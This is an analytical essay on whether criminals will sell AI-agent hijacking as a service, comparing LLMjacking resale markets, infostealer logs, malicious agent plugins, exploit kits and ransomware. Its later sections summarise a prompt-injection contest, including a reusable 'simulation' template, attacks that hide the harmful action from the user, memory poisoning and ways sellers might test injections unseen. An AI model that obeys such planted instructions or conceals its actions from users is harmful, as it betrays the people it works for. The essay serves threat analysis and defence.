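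A closed forum might still have enough members to support a business, and Dupont and colleagues had better access to such forums. Flare, the threat intelligence company where Paquette works, gave them access to a collection that runs from beginners' sites to vetted forums such as Exploit, XSS and RAMP. They found curiosity about AI, but also doubts about whether it worked and was safe to use. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* also mentions threads about short-lived services and disputes over quality. However, these conversations date from January to July 2025, a year before Proofpoint's report, and the researchers studied criminal uses of AI in general.

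Flashpoint responds that much of the tooling has moved out of sight, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports. That may be true, but Flashpoint also treats millions of posts as evidence that criminals are using AI more. Its theory is very hard to test because it gains support both when criminals talk and when they go quiet.

### Evidence that would settle the question

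Records of repeat purchases would be the most useful evidence. If police seized an injection seller's accounts, or a rival leaked them, renewals over several months would suggest that buyers were getting something for their money. Complaints would also help. Booter customers argued about outages and refunds, and people who rent an injection tool will presumably do the same whenever a developer's update stops it working. If buyers mostly complain that the tool never worked, it is probably overhyped, as WormGPT was.

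Investigators could also start from the victims. If several unrelated companies had lost data or money through their agents and the same wording appeared in all their inboxes, that would be much stronger evidence of a common supplier than repeated wording on public web pages, which proved little.

The sceptics need a study designed to find this trade. It would randomly sample threads from closed forums after July 2026, search for attacks on agents specifically, and count sellers and returning customers instead of posts. Finding no such trade would be most convincing if many people by then let agents handle their email and payments, because Hughes and colleagues themselves expect criminals to take an interest at that point.

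## The view that hijacked agents will be sold through existing markets for stolen access

People who hold the third view expect that sellers will never call the trade agent hijacking, so even a study like that could miss it. Criminals have for years sold the passwords, keys and browser sessions that people use to control their agents. If an accountant's AI assistant reads the company's email, someone who buys the accountant's session can have the assistant forward the invoices. The seller may not know that the account came with an assistant.

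Sellers of stolen access already have most of what they need to sell hijacked agents. Some spread infostealers, malware that copies passwords, keys and session cookies (small files that keep a browser logged in) from infected computers. They sell the data from each machine as a "log". Others, called access brokers, break into organisations and sell the access. Both groups have customers and ways to take payment, which a newcomer selling injections has to find. Established sellers also tend to stay in business. Kasada's *Q2 2026 Threat Report* (2026) counted 6,076 active sellers in the criminal market for accounts, 97.6% of whom carried over from the previous quarter.

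LLMjacking is the best example so far of this kind of seller taking on an AI product.

### From stolen cloud accounts to a storefront

The cloud-security company Sysdig first reported LLMjacking in May 2024. Morin (2026) writes in *LLMjacking* that the early attackers stole logins to companies' cloud accounts, checked which AI models each account could use and tried to run them. Some put a relay server in front of several stolen accounts so that people could use the models without seeing the logins. A reseller needs something like this, because customers who could see the logins would have no reason to keep paying.

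By September 2024, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, some attackers were selling stolen access to AI models to buyers who had been banned by AI companies or were in countries under sanctions. Attackers had also begun trying to switch on models that the victim had never enabled. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day, nearly three times its earlier figure, if the thieves used a leading model of the time. By early 2025 the trade was organised enough for Microsoft to take legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139.

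*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces a supply chain from the search for victims to the sale. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Pillar ran honeypots, decoys that look like exposed AI servers and record what visitors try to do. Owners expose real servers when they put a model or a test system on the public internet without a password. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

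Cohen and Fogel divide the work into three jobs. A network of bots scanned the internet for exposed models and MCP servers. A validator then tested what the bots had found by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and checking the quality of their answers. A site called silver.inc resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

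These jobs may be less separate than they seem. Cohen and Fogel tie the validator's servers to silver.inc, so one business probably did both the testing and selling. They link the scanner to this operation largely through timing, because the tests came two to eight hours after public scans. They leave open whether silver.inc ran its own scanner or only read results from public services that catalogue internet-connected machines. If it read public results, a newcomer could start the same business without a scanning partner.

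The 35,000 sessions were also attempts on decoys, so they are weak evidence of how much access silver.inc sold. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers.

### Stealing a model is not taking over an agent

Silver.inc's customers could use a model but got no access to a victim's inbox or payment account. An API key, a code that lets a program use a model at the account owner's expense, usually gives the same limited access. A thief with the key can run the model behind a company's agent, but the agent's instructions, memory and tools are in separate software the company has built around the model.

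Attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). A later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

The MCP campaign that Pillar saw comes closer to controlling an agent. An MCP server may connect to a company's files, databases or command line, and an attacker who finds one that has no password can use that access directly, without having to manipulate a model. Cohen and Fogel think the attackers were preparing to move deeper into company networks. But the honeypots recorded only reconnaissance, and Cohen and Fogel found no link between this campaign and silver.inc's shop.

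A group that Google calls UNC6993 used another method that could give attackers access to a working agent. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a fake page that invited people to join a group of AI users. The page sent them to the real AI service and had them copy their session data and paste it into a form, which let the attackers log in without a password or one-time code. If a victim had connected that account to an email inbox, the thief could presumably have ordered the assistant to search it. However, Google describes thieves running up bills and doesn't mention anyone commanding a victim's assistant.

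The Binance thieves did take over a working AI tool inside the company, but as one step in their own theft.

### The resale market in 2026

In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that attacks on AI accounts and computing power had grown markedly that year. According to 龙's account of the interview on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers target the AI gold mine"), Google's researchers had found dark-web sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promised free replacement credentials if the AI company banned the account.

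Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) followed in November, based on break-ins its Mandiant business had investigated. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google had begun to see some criminals specialise in getting access while others ran what it calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys behind one gateway and sell access to it. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a mixer that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left one company with almost $1 million in charges. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that Google believes Jet Night, a service with an unlimited plan at that price, runs on stolen keys.

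Cheap access doesn't have to be stolen, though. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who register fake accounts in bulk and pool the free credits that cloud companies give new customers. One of these sellers, Poison Claude, accidentally exposed records showing nearly 900 active users.

| Offer | Price | Where the access comes from |
|---|---|---|
| silver.inc, more than 30 AI providers | 40–60% off | Exposed servers, according to Cohen and Fogel |
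| Dark-web accounts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Up to 97% off, sometimes with free replacement | Not stated for each seller |
| Jet Night, unlimited plan | About $60 a month | Stolen keys, Google believes |
| CloseRouter, commercial and downloadable models | About $0.10 per million tokens | Not stated |
| Poison Claude, Anthropic's models | Below the official price | Pooled $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service |

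A discount alone can't prove theft. Pogorelec reports that CloseRouter charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model, about 95% less than the official service's $1.12. But anyone can download GLM and run it on rented machines. The reseller may have stolen the computing power, found a cheaper way to supply it or passed off a weaker model as GLM. Unit 42 warns that some resellers send customers' prompts to inferior models.

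Victims' bills are better evidence than advertisements because they show that somebody used the stolen access. Google's investigators saw charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and in one case thieves made more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours. A reseller that paid for its usage and charged customers $60 a month would need nearly 17,000 monthly payments to cover a $1 million bill.

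Resold model access therefore nearly passes all five tests for a commodity service. Sellers post prices and compete, customers need little skill, monthly plans suggest repeat sales, and free replacement keeps the product working. So far, there is much less evidence that injection generators pass these tests. But people who buy resold access wouldn't necessarily pay for hijacked agents, since a programmer who wants cheap help with code has no use for a stranger's inbox. Unit 42 says many of the resellers' customers are developers looking for cheap access, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that users in China are getting around restrictions on American models.

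### Scanners that run on stolen keys

Some buyers of stolen AI keys want to use them for attacks. MONST3R-AI, a scanning agent that Bitsight found on a restricted forum, lets a buyer paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, set a spending limit and supply a list of targets. The scanner's seller doesn't have to host or pay for a model. The tool's dashboard listed 1,072 findings across 199 computers, which Bitsight couldn't verify. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for running scanners like this.

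The agent that Symantec captured in a honeypot in the summer of 2026 also ran on a stranger's model. This saved its operators money and hid them from the AI company, which might otherwise have banned them. Poireault reports that the agent had about 74 tools, for jobs such as breaking into websites and stealing databases, and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

Both cases involve stolen model access. Tools like MONST3R-AI increase demand for keys, which may encourage infostealer operators to look for them. But these tools create no demand for control over a victim's agent.

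### Plugins that deliver ordinary malware

Criminals can also use agent plugins to spread malware they already have. The FakeGit campaign, which researchers attribute to a group they call Water Kurita, did this with fake AI skills and MCP servers. Pogorelec reports that one fake imitated a product called Docker MCP Gateway so that public AI registries would list it. These catalogues gave the group a way to reach people already looking for plugins to install.

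The best-documented case from a plugin registry involves OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on. In February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal, the file-checking service, reported malicious and insecure skills (plugins) for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes packages that looked like OpenClaw skills but contained hidden routines for running unauthorised code. Such a skill could use OpenClaw's permissions to download more malware or to find private files and send them out.

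OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal examine every skill published on ClawHub, its public marketplace. The check looks at what a package's code does, including any unsafe instructions in it, and then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This makes it harder to distribute malware through ClawHub, but criminals can still put a package on GitHub or in a registry with weaker checks. Google thinks skills could attract many kinds of criminal because they are easy to make and share.

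A malicious skill may hijack the agent, infect the computer, or both. An ordinary malware gang only needs to infect the computer, because it can then sell the passwords it finds through its usual channels, even if the agent never obeys a hostile instruction.

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their programs to different AI providers. The group planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub credentials from computers used to build software. Google reports that the group then made money from the credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. This is the clearest case of what the third view predicts, in which criminals attack AI software and established gangs profit from what they steal. But the credentials were valuable because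 they gave access to companies' cloud systems, and the gangs would have wanted them even if no agent had been involved.

Google adds that intruders could use a company's own AI systems to find and collect sensitive data. A buyer might then pay more for access to a network that has a capable agent in it, though Google gives no example of a buyer who did.

### Agents' keys in the logs

Infostealers already collect the credentials that agents use. The identity company Okta examined a batch of logs that a seller gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. The logs came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found 561 session tokens (the part of a cookie that proves a user has logged in) for Anthropic's services, 164 of them unexpired, and 32 for the coding tool Cursor, 16 of them unexpired. It also found 24 working API keys for four AI services.

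That is a small number of working keys from nearly 6,000 computers, but paid logs may contain more, since sellers presumably don't give away their best ones. The session figures may overstate how many sessions are usable, because a token that hasn't expired can still fail if the owner has logged out or the company blocks logins from unfamiliar addresses.

A larger problem for anyone hoping to sell agents separately is that a working Google token can open a person's email directly. According to Okta, the logs contained 9,213 unexpired Google tokens, and about seven in ten computers had at least one Google token, expired or not. A buyer with a working token could read the messages without an agent, so control of the agent would add value mainly where the agent can reach more than the person's own login can, or can search a large collection much faster.

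Malware developers are adapting to agents. Okta says newer infostealers have specific rules for finding AI keys and the settings files of AI tools, and SecurityBrief US reports that Google's research found the same change. A coding assistant's settings files can contain unencrypted keys and details of the models it uses. Google also found that average marketplace prices for AI credentials had more than doubled during 2026, with strong demand for accounts at Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Those buyers may only want cheap access to AI, but a settings file could also help a criminal take over the agent itself.

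Finding a particular target among millions of logs used to take patience. A marketplace that the security company Hudson Rock discovered in November 2026 uses AI to do some of the sorting. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes listings with estimates of who owns each infected computer, where that person works and which accounts are worth buying. Customers can search in plain language for something like "citrix access to healthcare provider". (Citrix is software for working on a company's computers remotely.) One listing offered a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, probably from the front desk, with 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies for $10.

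The same system could presumably handle a search for "an agent that can make payments" if the log contained enough clues about the agent's permissions. The seller would need to describe the data better, but wouldn't need a new kind of attack. However, Hudson Rock's examples involve ordinary workplace access, and it didn't confirm any completed purchases or check the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs. It did match several advertised logs to its own records and found that some came from computers infected within the previous 24 hours.

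### How long stolen access lasts

A stolen key can stop working as soon as its owner notices. Okta reports that some AI companies detect abuse, log out the affected users and remove their payment cards. Customers can cap spending on a key or restrict it to approved addresses. A newer defence ties a session to one device, so a copied cookie fails elsewhere. Chrome has supported this defence on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but websites must also adopt it, and Okta says it is still at an early stage.

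Thieves therefore work quickly. Unit 42 has investigated cases in which criminals added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim found out. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud service while watching the billing page to track the cost of the theft.

Resellers of stolen model access can tolerate keys that stop working because one source of computing power is as good as another. If a customer loses a Claude account, the seller supplies another and the customer carries on. But a buyer who has paid for access to a particular company's finance agent can't use another company's agent instead. Sellers of hijacked agents would therefore find it much harder to offer the free replacements that make stolen model access dependable, unless they had many victims of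 the same kind or the buyer didn't care which company to steal from.

Attackers who hijack agents with hostile content don't need stolen access, which is the strongest reason to doubt that existing markets will cover the whole trade. A criminal can send an injection by email or calendar invitation to every address on a list, without stealing any passwords or first infecting each victim's computer, as an infostealer operator must. Changing the password afterwards doesn't remove the message from the inbox.

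Instructions planted on web pages work only if the model obeys them, and in trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models seldom followed the generic ones found there. A thief with a working session gives orders as the user, so training a model to put the user's instructions first doesn't stop the thief. The developer may still require confirmation for a payment, but the thief may be able to give it.

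Criminals could also combine the two methods. Google warns that attackers could use prompt injection to steal credentials that a badly written skill has left exposed. A specialist who did this could sell the credentials to the people who already buy logs, without having to rent out the injection or teach anyone to use it. Those buyers would have no reason to ask how the seller got the credentials.

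## Does one attack work on many agents, and for how long? The evidence from exploit kits

Anyone who sells a way to hijack agents, whether by subscription or per inbox, needs it to work on many victims. It must also keep working for as long as customers pay, unless the seller can replace it cheaply when developers block it.

Sellers of exploit kits faced this problem for a decade, because their kits attacked flaws in web browsers that software companies kept fixing. The business survived until 2016 and then collapsed within months. Its history gives some idea of how much patching a criminal service can withstand.

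### How exploit kits made money

A victim usually started by visiting a legitimate website that criminals had hacked. Hidden code there sent the browser through several other addresses to the kit's page, which identified the visitor's operating system, browser and add-ons, then chose an attack to match. The add-ons were mostly Java, which ran small programs, Flash, which played video, and PDF readers. If the attack succeeded, the computer downloaded and ran whatever malware the kit's customer had supplied. Sophos' *A closer look at the Angler exploit kit* reports that Angler, the leading kit of the mid-2010s, could build unique code for each visitor, which made it harder for security products to recognise.

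The attack and the malware were separate products, so a bank thief and a seller of fake antivirus software could use the same kit without having to understand browsers.

The early kits, which date back at least to MPack in 2006, sold for a one-off fee. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) reports that a single-domain licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in November 2009 and that later versions started at $2,200. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, introduced rental. For $50 an hour or up to $500 a month, a customer got a working server, and Blackhole's author registered the domains, updated the attacks and provided support. The customer still had to supply the visitors and the malware.

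The author, known as Paunch, had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2013). At $500 each, that income would come from only about 100 full-price renters at a time, so the 1,000 customers probably include many who rented briefly and left.

Other businesses sold services that Blackhole did not include. One called SellMeYourTraffic paid website owners $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits and secretly passed the visitors to Blackhole servers. Pay-per-install services sold infected computers by the thousand. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services with programs that imitated the services' own downloaders, and collected more than a million malware files in six months. Customers supplied a program, chose the countries and paid for each computer on which it ran. A thousand installations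 cost $100 to $180 in the most popular countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 or $8 in the least popular, mostly in Asia. Twelve of the 20 most common malware families at the time spread this way.

Pay-per-install also shifted the cost of failed attacks from the customer to the seller. Someone who rented Blackhole paid the same rent however many visitors escaped infection, but a pay-per-install customer paid only for successful infections. A seller of hijacked agents could charge the same way. An injection that fails 199 times out of 200 would be a poor tool to rent out, but a seller who can send it cheaply to a million inboxes might still make money by charging for each agent it takes over.

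### How quickly the attacks wore out

Grier and colleagues studied 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites. They collected more than 10,000 malware files from these addresses and a second list, ran samples on isolated computers and sorted them by behaviour. About 47% of the hacked websites led to a recognisable kit, and 28% led to Blackhole alone. Another 49% led straight to a malware file, so the researchers could not tell whether a kit was responsible. The attacks delivered at least 32 malware families.

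The researchers also used records of domain lookups, mostly from one American internet provider, to estimate how long each site stayed in use. The domains that hosted the attacks lasted a median of 2.5 hours, while the hacked websites that supplied the visitors had existed for a median of 44 days, in data that covered at most 60 days. When a kit's domain disappeared, its operator could send the same stream of visitors to a new one. Google's warnings often came too late. Google directly listed a minority of the attack domains, and the typical listed domain had received visitors for 17 hours by then.

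Malware owners also had to repackage their programs, which changes how a program looks to antivirus software without changing what it does. Caballero and colleagues found that owners repackaged their malware every 11 days on average, and that some did so twice a day. Criminals could buy tools for repackaging.

New browser attacks cost much more than new domains and disguises. Krebs on Security reports that a broker working with Paunch announced a $100,000 budget for undisclosed flaws in early 2013 and later doubled it. Some of the purchases went into a more exclusive kit, Cool, which rented for $10,000 a month. The attacks also became outdated quickly. Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* found that none of the ten flaws that kits used most in 2015 was still in the top ten a year later.

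Allodi, Kotov and Massacci, in *MalwareLab*, tested how well exploit kits work when nobody updates them. They ran ten kits, all released between 2007 and 2011 and leaked from criminal markets, against computers with Windows XP, Vista or 7. Each computer had a random mix of browsers and add-ons from the same two-year period, chosen from 247 versions released between 2005 and 2013. They replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back whenever a kit installed it.

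Most of the kits worked mainly on software from 2005 to 2009 and did much worse on anything newer. Bleeding Life, a 2010 kit, did best on software from 2009 to 2011 and failed on anything later. Crimepack and Shaman's Dream infected fewer computers at their peak but still had some success on software from 2010 to 2012. Six others performed identically throughout, which suggests that their sellers had copied each other or renamed the same product.

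Eleonore performed best. The version tested came out in 2011, yet it infected about half of the computers with software from 2006 to 2008. A kit could evidently make money from flaws that were years old, because so many people hadn't installed the fixes. The experiment doesn't show how many people that was, since it tested software from every period equally, while real computers with very old software become rarer each year.

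An earlier attempt at the experiment happened to show that, on a computer with the flaw it targeted, each attack either worked every time or never worked. A seller could therefore test a kit once on a given combination of software and know which attacks would work for the customer.

### Why the business collapsed

Russian police arrested Paunch and about a dozen associates in October 2013, and a court sentenced him to seven years in April 2016, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Blackhole disappeared, and other kits competed to replace it. Angler won, and Unit 42 says it rented for a few thousand dollars a month.

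Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) reports that a Russian gang called Lurk built Angler to deliver its own banking malware, then opened it to paying customers in 2013, when better bank security was cutting into the gang's income. By 2015 it was bigger than Blackhole had been. Biasini, a researcher at Cisco, traced about half of Angler's activity to a single operator, who attacked up to 90,000 people a day and made an estimated $30 million a year from ransomware. Cisco blocked its customers from reaching that operator's servers and published the details so others could too. Angler still accounted for around two thirds of all exploit-kit traffic in early 2016, according to SecurityWeek.

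The Angler exploit kit vanished in June 2016, within a week of Russian authorities arresting about 50 people over the Lurk malware. Customers moved to two rivals, Rig and Neutrino. Loeb (2016) reports that Neutrino doubled its rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month and stopped offering weekly rentals. The situation resembled the aftermath of Blackhole, an earlier kit, and Biasini expected that a new and better kit would again follow.

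No new kit of that size appeared. Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* cites a 93% fall in kit activity between January and September 2016. Neutrino and another large kit, Nuclear, also stopped operating that year.

The arrests can explain only part of this. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) shows Angler's traffic already dropping in mid-May, and a major ransomware campaign had begun using Neutrino by 11 May. By 20 June, total kit traffic had fallen 96% since the start of April. If Angler had about two thirds of the market, its loss alone couldn't have caused a drop that large. The rise in Neutrino's rent suggests customers still wanted kits and had fewer to choose from.

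The supply of usable flaws had changed since 2013. Microsoft (2016) reports that Java made up almost half of the malicious page objects it detected in some quarters of 2014 and a negligible share by the end of 2015. Java had begun to require a digital signature for programs that ran in the browser, Internet Explorer had started blocking outdated add-ons, and Microsoft's new browser, Edge, didn't support Java. Kit developers turned to Flash, which supplied six of their ten favourite flaws in 2016.

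Then they ran out of new flaws in Flash as well. In May 2017, Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* noted that kits had gone a full year without adding an attack on any newly repaired flaw. Almost any computer with the past year's updates installed was safe from them. People were also moving to browsers that were harder to attack. Unit 42 (2017) found kits largely ineffective against Chrome, which had already gone through four major versions that year, while Edge and Internet Explorer 11 together were down to 19% of desktop browsers.

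Adobe supported Flash until the end of 2020, so the end of Flash came too late to explain the collapse of the exploit kit trade. By then, Recorded Future's *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) was describing a trade that was smaller but still active.

Events in June 2016 provide a rough test of these explanations. Necurs, a huge network of infected computers that sent ransomware by email, went quiet at about the same time as Angler, and Biasini found signs that the same people were connected to both. Unlike Angler, Necurs came back after about three weeks. Malicious email relies on deceiving people, so its senders didn't need new browser flaws. Necurs' operators may simply have escaped arrest, but the contrast fits the view that arrests explain when the leading kits disappeared and better browsers explain why nobody replaced them.

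### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario combined an ordinary request from a user, a place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action for the attacker to trigger. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

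In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Over three weeks, 8,648 (3.2%) of the roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%).

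These rates are hard to compare with those for exploit kits because they count different things.

| Attack | Success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits in general | 15–25% | Visitors infected, according to sellers' advertisements |
| Blackhole | 9–14% | Visitors infected, from pictures of its control panel |
| Angler | About 40% | Attempted attacks that worked, by Cisco's estimate |
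| All entries in the injection contest | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model | Every attempt, including failed drafts |
| The 44 contest attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81%, depending on the model | Repeats of finished attacks on other models |

The contest's overall success rates include failed drafts, which somebody renting an injection wouldn't pay for, so they may understate how well a finished product would work. In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Entrants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a criminal who emails a stranger's assistant knows neither. Most of the models also had their step-by-step reasoning turned off, and reasoning may help them resist. Of a set of proven attacks, 30% worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

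The models date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. The rates of 0.5% and 8.5% therefore measure what skilled people could do to those models under generous conditions.

### Whether one attack works on many agents

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. 53% of the attacks worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

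How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time, while those that worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A criminal who found a way past the best-defended model could therefore sell it for use against most of the others, but attacks developed on weakly defended models would be useless against the best-defended one.

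One entrant in the contest also wrote something close to a kit, a template that told the model that the situation was a simulation. With a sentence or a few words changed, it succeeded at least once in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The fixed text got the model to obey and the changeable text named the action, much as Blackhole kept its browser attacks separate from the customer's malware. This is the best evidence so far that a specialist could write an injection once and let unskilled buyers fill in the action they want.

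However, the template has 63 recorded successes, too few to cover every combination of the 21 scenarios and nine models. These successes don't show how often a buyer's first attempt would work.

Attacks are unreliable even against a single model. When the researchers repeated attacks on the same models that had fallen for them, some failed. The Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to hijack, obeyed at least half of the attacks that had worked on them before. A seller of injections could therefore give an honest demonstration and still face a refund request when the same attack later failed on the same model. An exploit kit's attack worked much more predictably on a browser with the flaw it targeted.

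Kits also checked the visitor's software before choosing an attack. An attacker who plants an email or calendar invitation has to write it without knowing which assistant will read it or what tools that assistant has. A web page can adapt to the visitor, so a seller trying to imitate Blackhole closely would probably start with agents that browse the web.

### Repairs reach hosted agents at once

In 2011, the Eleonore kit could still exploit browsers that were several years out of date because each owner had to install the patches. Most people who use a hosted agent, such as a chatbot company's own browser assistant, can't put off updates this way. When the developer changes the model or adds a filter, every user gets the change at the same time, so an attacker can't keep using an old injection on people who haven't updated.

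Old attacks can be much less effective on a new model, but some still work. Of the contest's proven attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which none of the entrants had targeted.

The remaining 16% illustrates why the comparison with browsers fails. A browser company can usually fix a flaw permanently, but prompt injection may never get such a fix, as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in comparing it with SQL injection. If a developer blocks one template, the seller can look for another.

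Finding another injection may not cost much. The contest's $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 for each successful attack, while Paunch's broker set aside $100,000 or more to buy browser flaws. Prize money is a poor measure of labour costs, and most of the successes were against weaker models. But browser flaws became so scarce in 2016 that kit sellers had nothing new to offer, whereas injections showed no sign of running out during the contest, as entrants' successes against every model rose roughly in line with their attempts.

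The seller's harder task may be testing attacks without being noticed. Pay-per-install services told their customers not to check malware on free online scanners, because the scanners passed samples to antivirus companies. Customers could instead test privately with copies of the antivirus programs. A seller can't get a private copy of a hosted model, so they have to test each new injection through the developer's own service, where the developer can look for suspicious patterns and learn from them. Stolen accounts would hide the seller's identity but not the text of the attack. The seller could avoid this exposure by practising on a downloadable model, but the contest's results for Qwen3 VL suggest that attacks developed this way would fail against the best hosted models.

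The models in the contest stayed the same for three weeks, so no one had to keep an attack working while a developer tried to stop it. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new models. If they also rerun the old attacks each time, the results will show how quickly an injection stops working, which a seller would need to know to set a monthly price.

### Taking away what the attack needs

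Browser companies did the most damage to exploit kits when they removed Java from the browser instead of relying on patches. Developers can similarly remove abilities from agents. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an email from a stranger, find a confidential file and send it out. If developers remove any one of these abilities, that theft fails even if the model follows all of the stranger's instructions.

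Some of these limits already exist. Some agents won't automatically open a web address unless it is already publicly indexed, which stops an attacker from sending out stolen data in a specially crafted link. Others can browse while logged out, so an agent hijacked in that mode has no accounts to misuse. These limits don't depend on the attacker's wording, so a seller can't get around them by writing a better template.

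They are also inconvenient. Few people missed Java in their browser, but an email assistant that can't read messages from strangers or send replies loses most of its purpose. Developers will probably keep all three abilities in their most popular products and rely on filters, training and requests for confirmation. The Forum warns that people may click through these requests without reading them. That leaves some market for injections, though a smaller one than you would expect from the number of people with agents.

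Agents that companies or hobbyists run for themselves are the nearest equivalent to an out-of-date browser, because their owners have to install updates and may put off replacing a model that a business process depends on. If an agent uses a downloadable model, an attacker can download the same model and practise on it unobserved for as long as necessary. In the contest, downloadable models were also generally easier to hijack than the leading hosted ones.

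But a downloadable model is only part of such an agent. Two companies may run the same model with different tools, instructions and permissions, and the action the buyer chooses has to fit each setup. Exploit kits didn't have this problem because Internet Explorer with an old version of Flash was much the same on everybody's computer. The most convenient target would be a popular agent that thousands of people install with its standard settings and seldom update.

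Malicious plugins for those agents age in a similar way. Removing one from a registry stops new installations from that registry, but copies already installed may remain. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers now send users to directories of vetted tools but also let users and companies add their own.

An attack that plants something in an agent's memory can also keep affecting the agent after the developer fixes the flaw, because an update can block new injections without removing what earlier ones stored. A buyer who paid once for a hijacked agent might then keep some influence over it for months, even if the seller's product stopped working the next day.

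## Can buyers turn a hijacked agent into money? The evidence from ransomware and phishing services

Controlling someone else's agent doesn't by itself earn a buyer any money. People who rent criminal tools want an income, so a hijacking service would have to give them a dependable way to turn access into money, or deliver something they can already turn into money. Ransomware gangs do the first by demanding payment as part of the attack. Phishing services deliver a working login to somebody's email, which criminals have long known how to use, and leave the customer to collect the money.

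### How ransomware gangs share the work and the money

In ransomware-as-a-service, developers write the program that locks a victim's files, and partners called affiliates carry out the attacks. The developers also run a control panel where affiliates prepare attacks, a chat page for negotiating with victims, and a leak site that names victims who haven't paid and publishes their files.

An affiliate needs a way into a company's network and can buy one from an access broker. The affiliate then finds the most important computers, copies confidential files, tries to destroy the backups and runs the ransomware. The victim finds a note linking to the chat page, where the affiliate or a specialist negotiator haggles over the price. A victim who pays, usually in cryptocurrency, should get a key that unlocks the files. The developers and the affiliate split the money, and launderers pass it through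 a series of accounts and exchanges until someone can withdraw it as ordinary currency.

Affiliates usually keep 70% to 80% of the ransom, according to *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026). The developers give up this share to get skilled people to do the slow and risky part of the job. Affiliates need little money to start, and the developers earn nothing from an attack that fails, so they have good reason to keep the software working. Someone who is good at breaking into networks but can't write reliable encryption can still earn most of a large ransom.

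The best affiliates can also choose between gangs. The two largest gangs of 2026 are Qilin and The Gentlemen. Palmer quotes Mantas Sabeckis of Nord Security, who thinks the founder of The Gentlemen used to run a leading affiliate crew for Qilin. After a dispute over an unpaid share, the founder apparently complained to an underground forum and lost, then started The Gentlemen and lured former colleagues away by offering them a 90% share.

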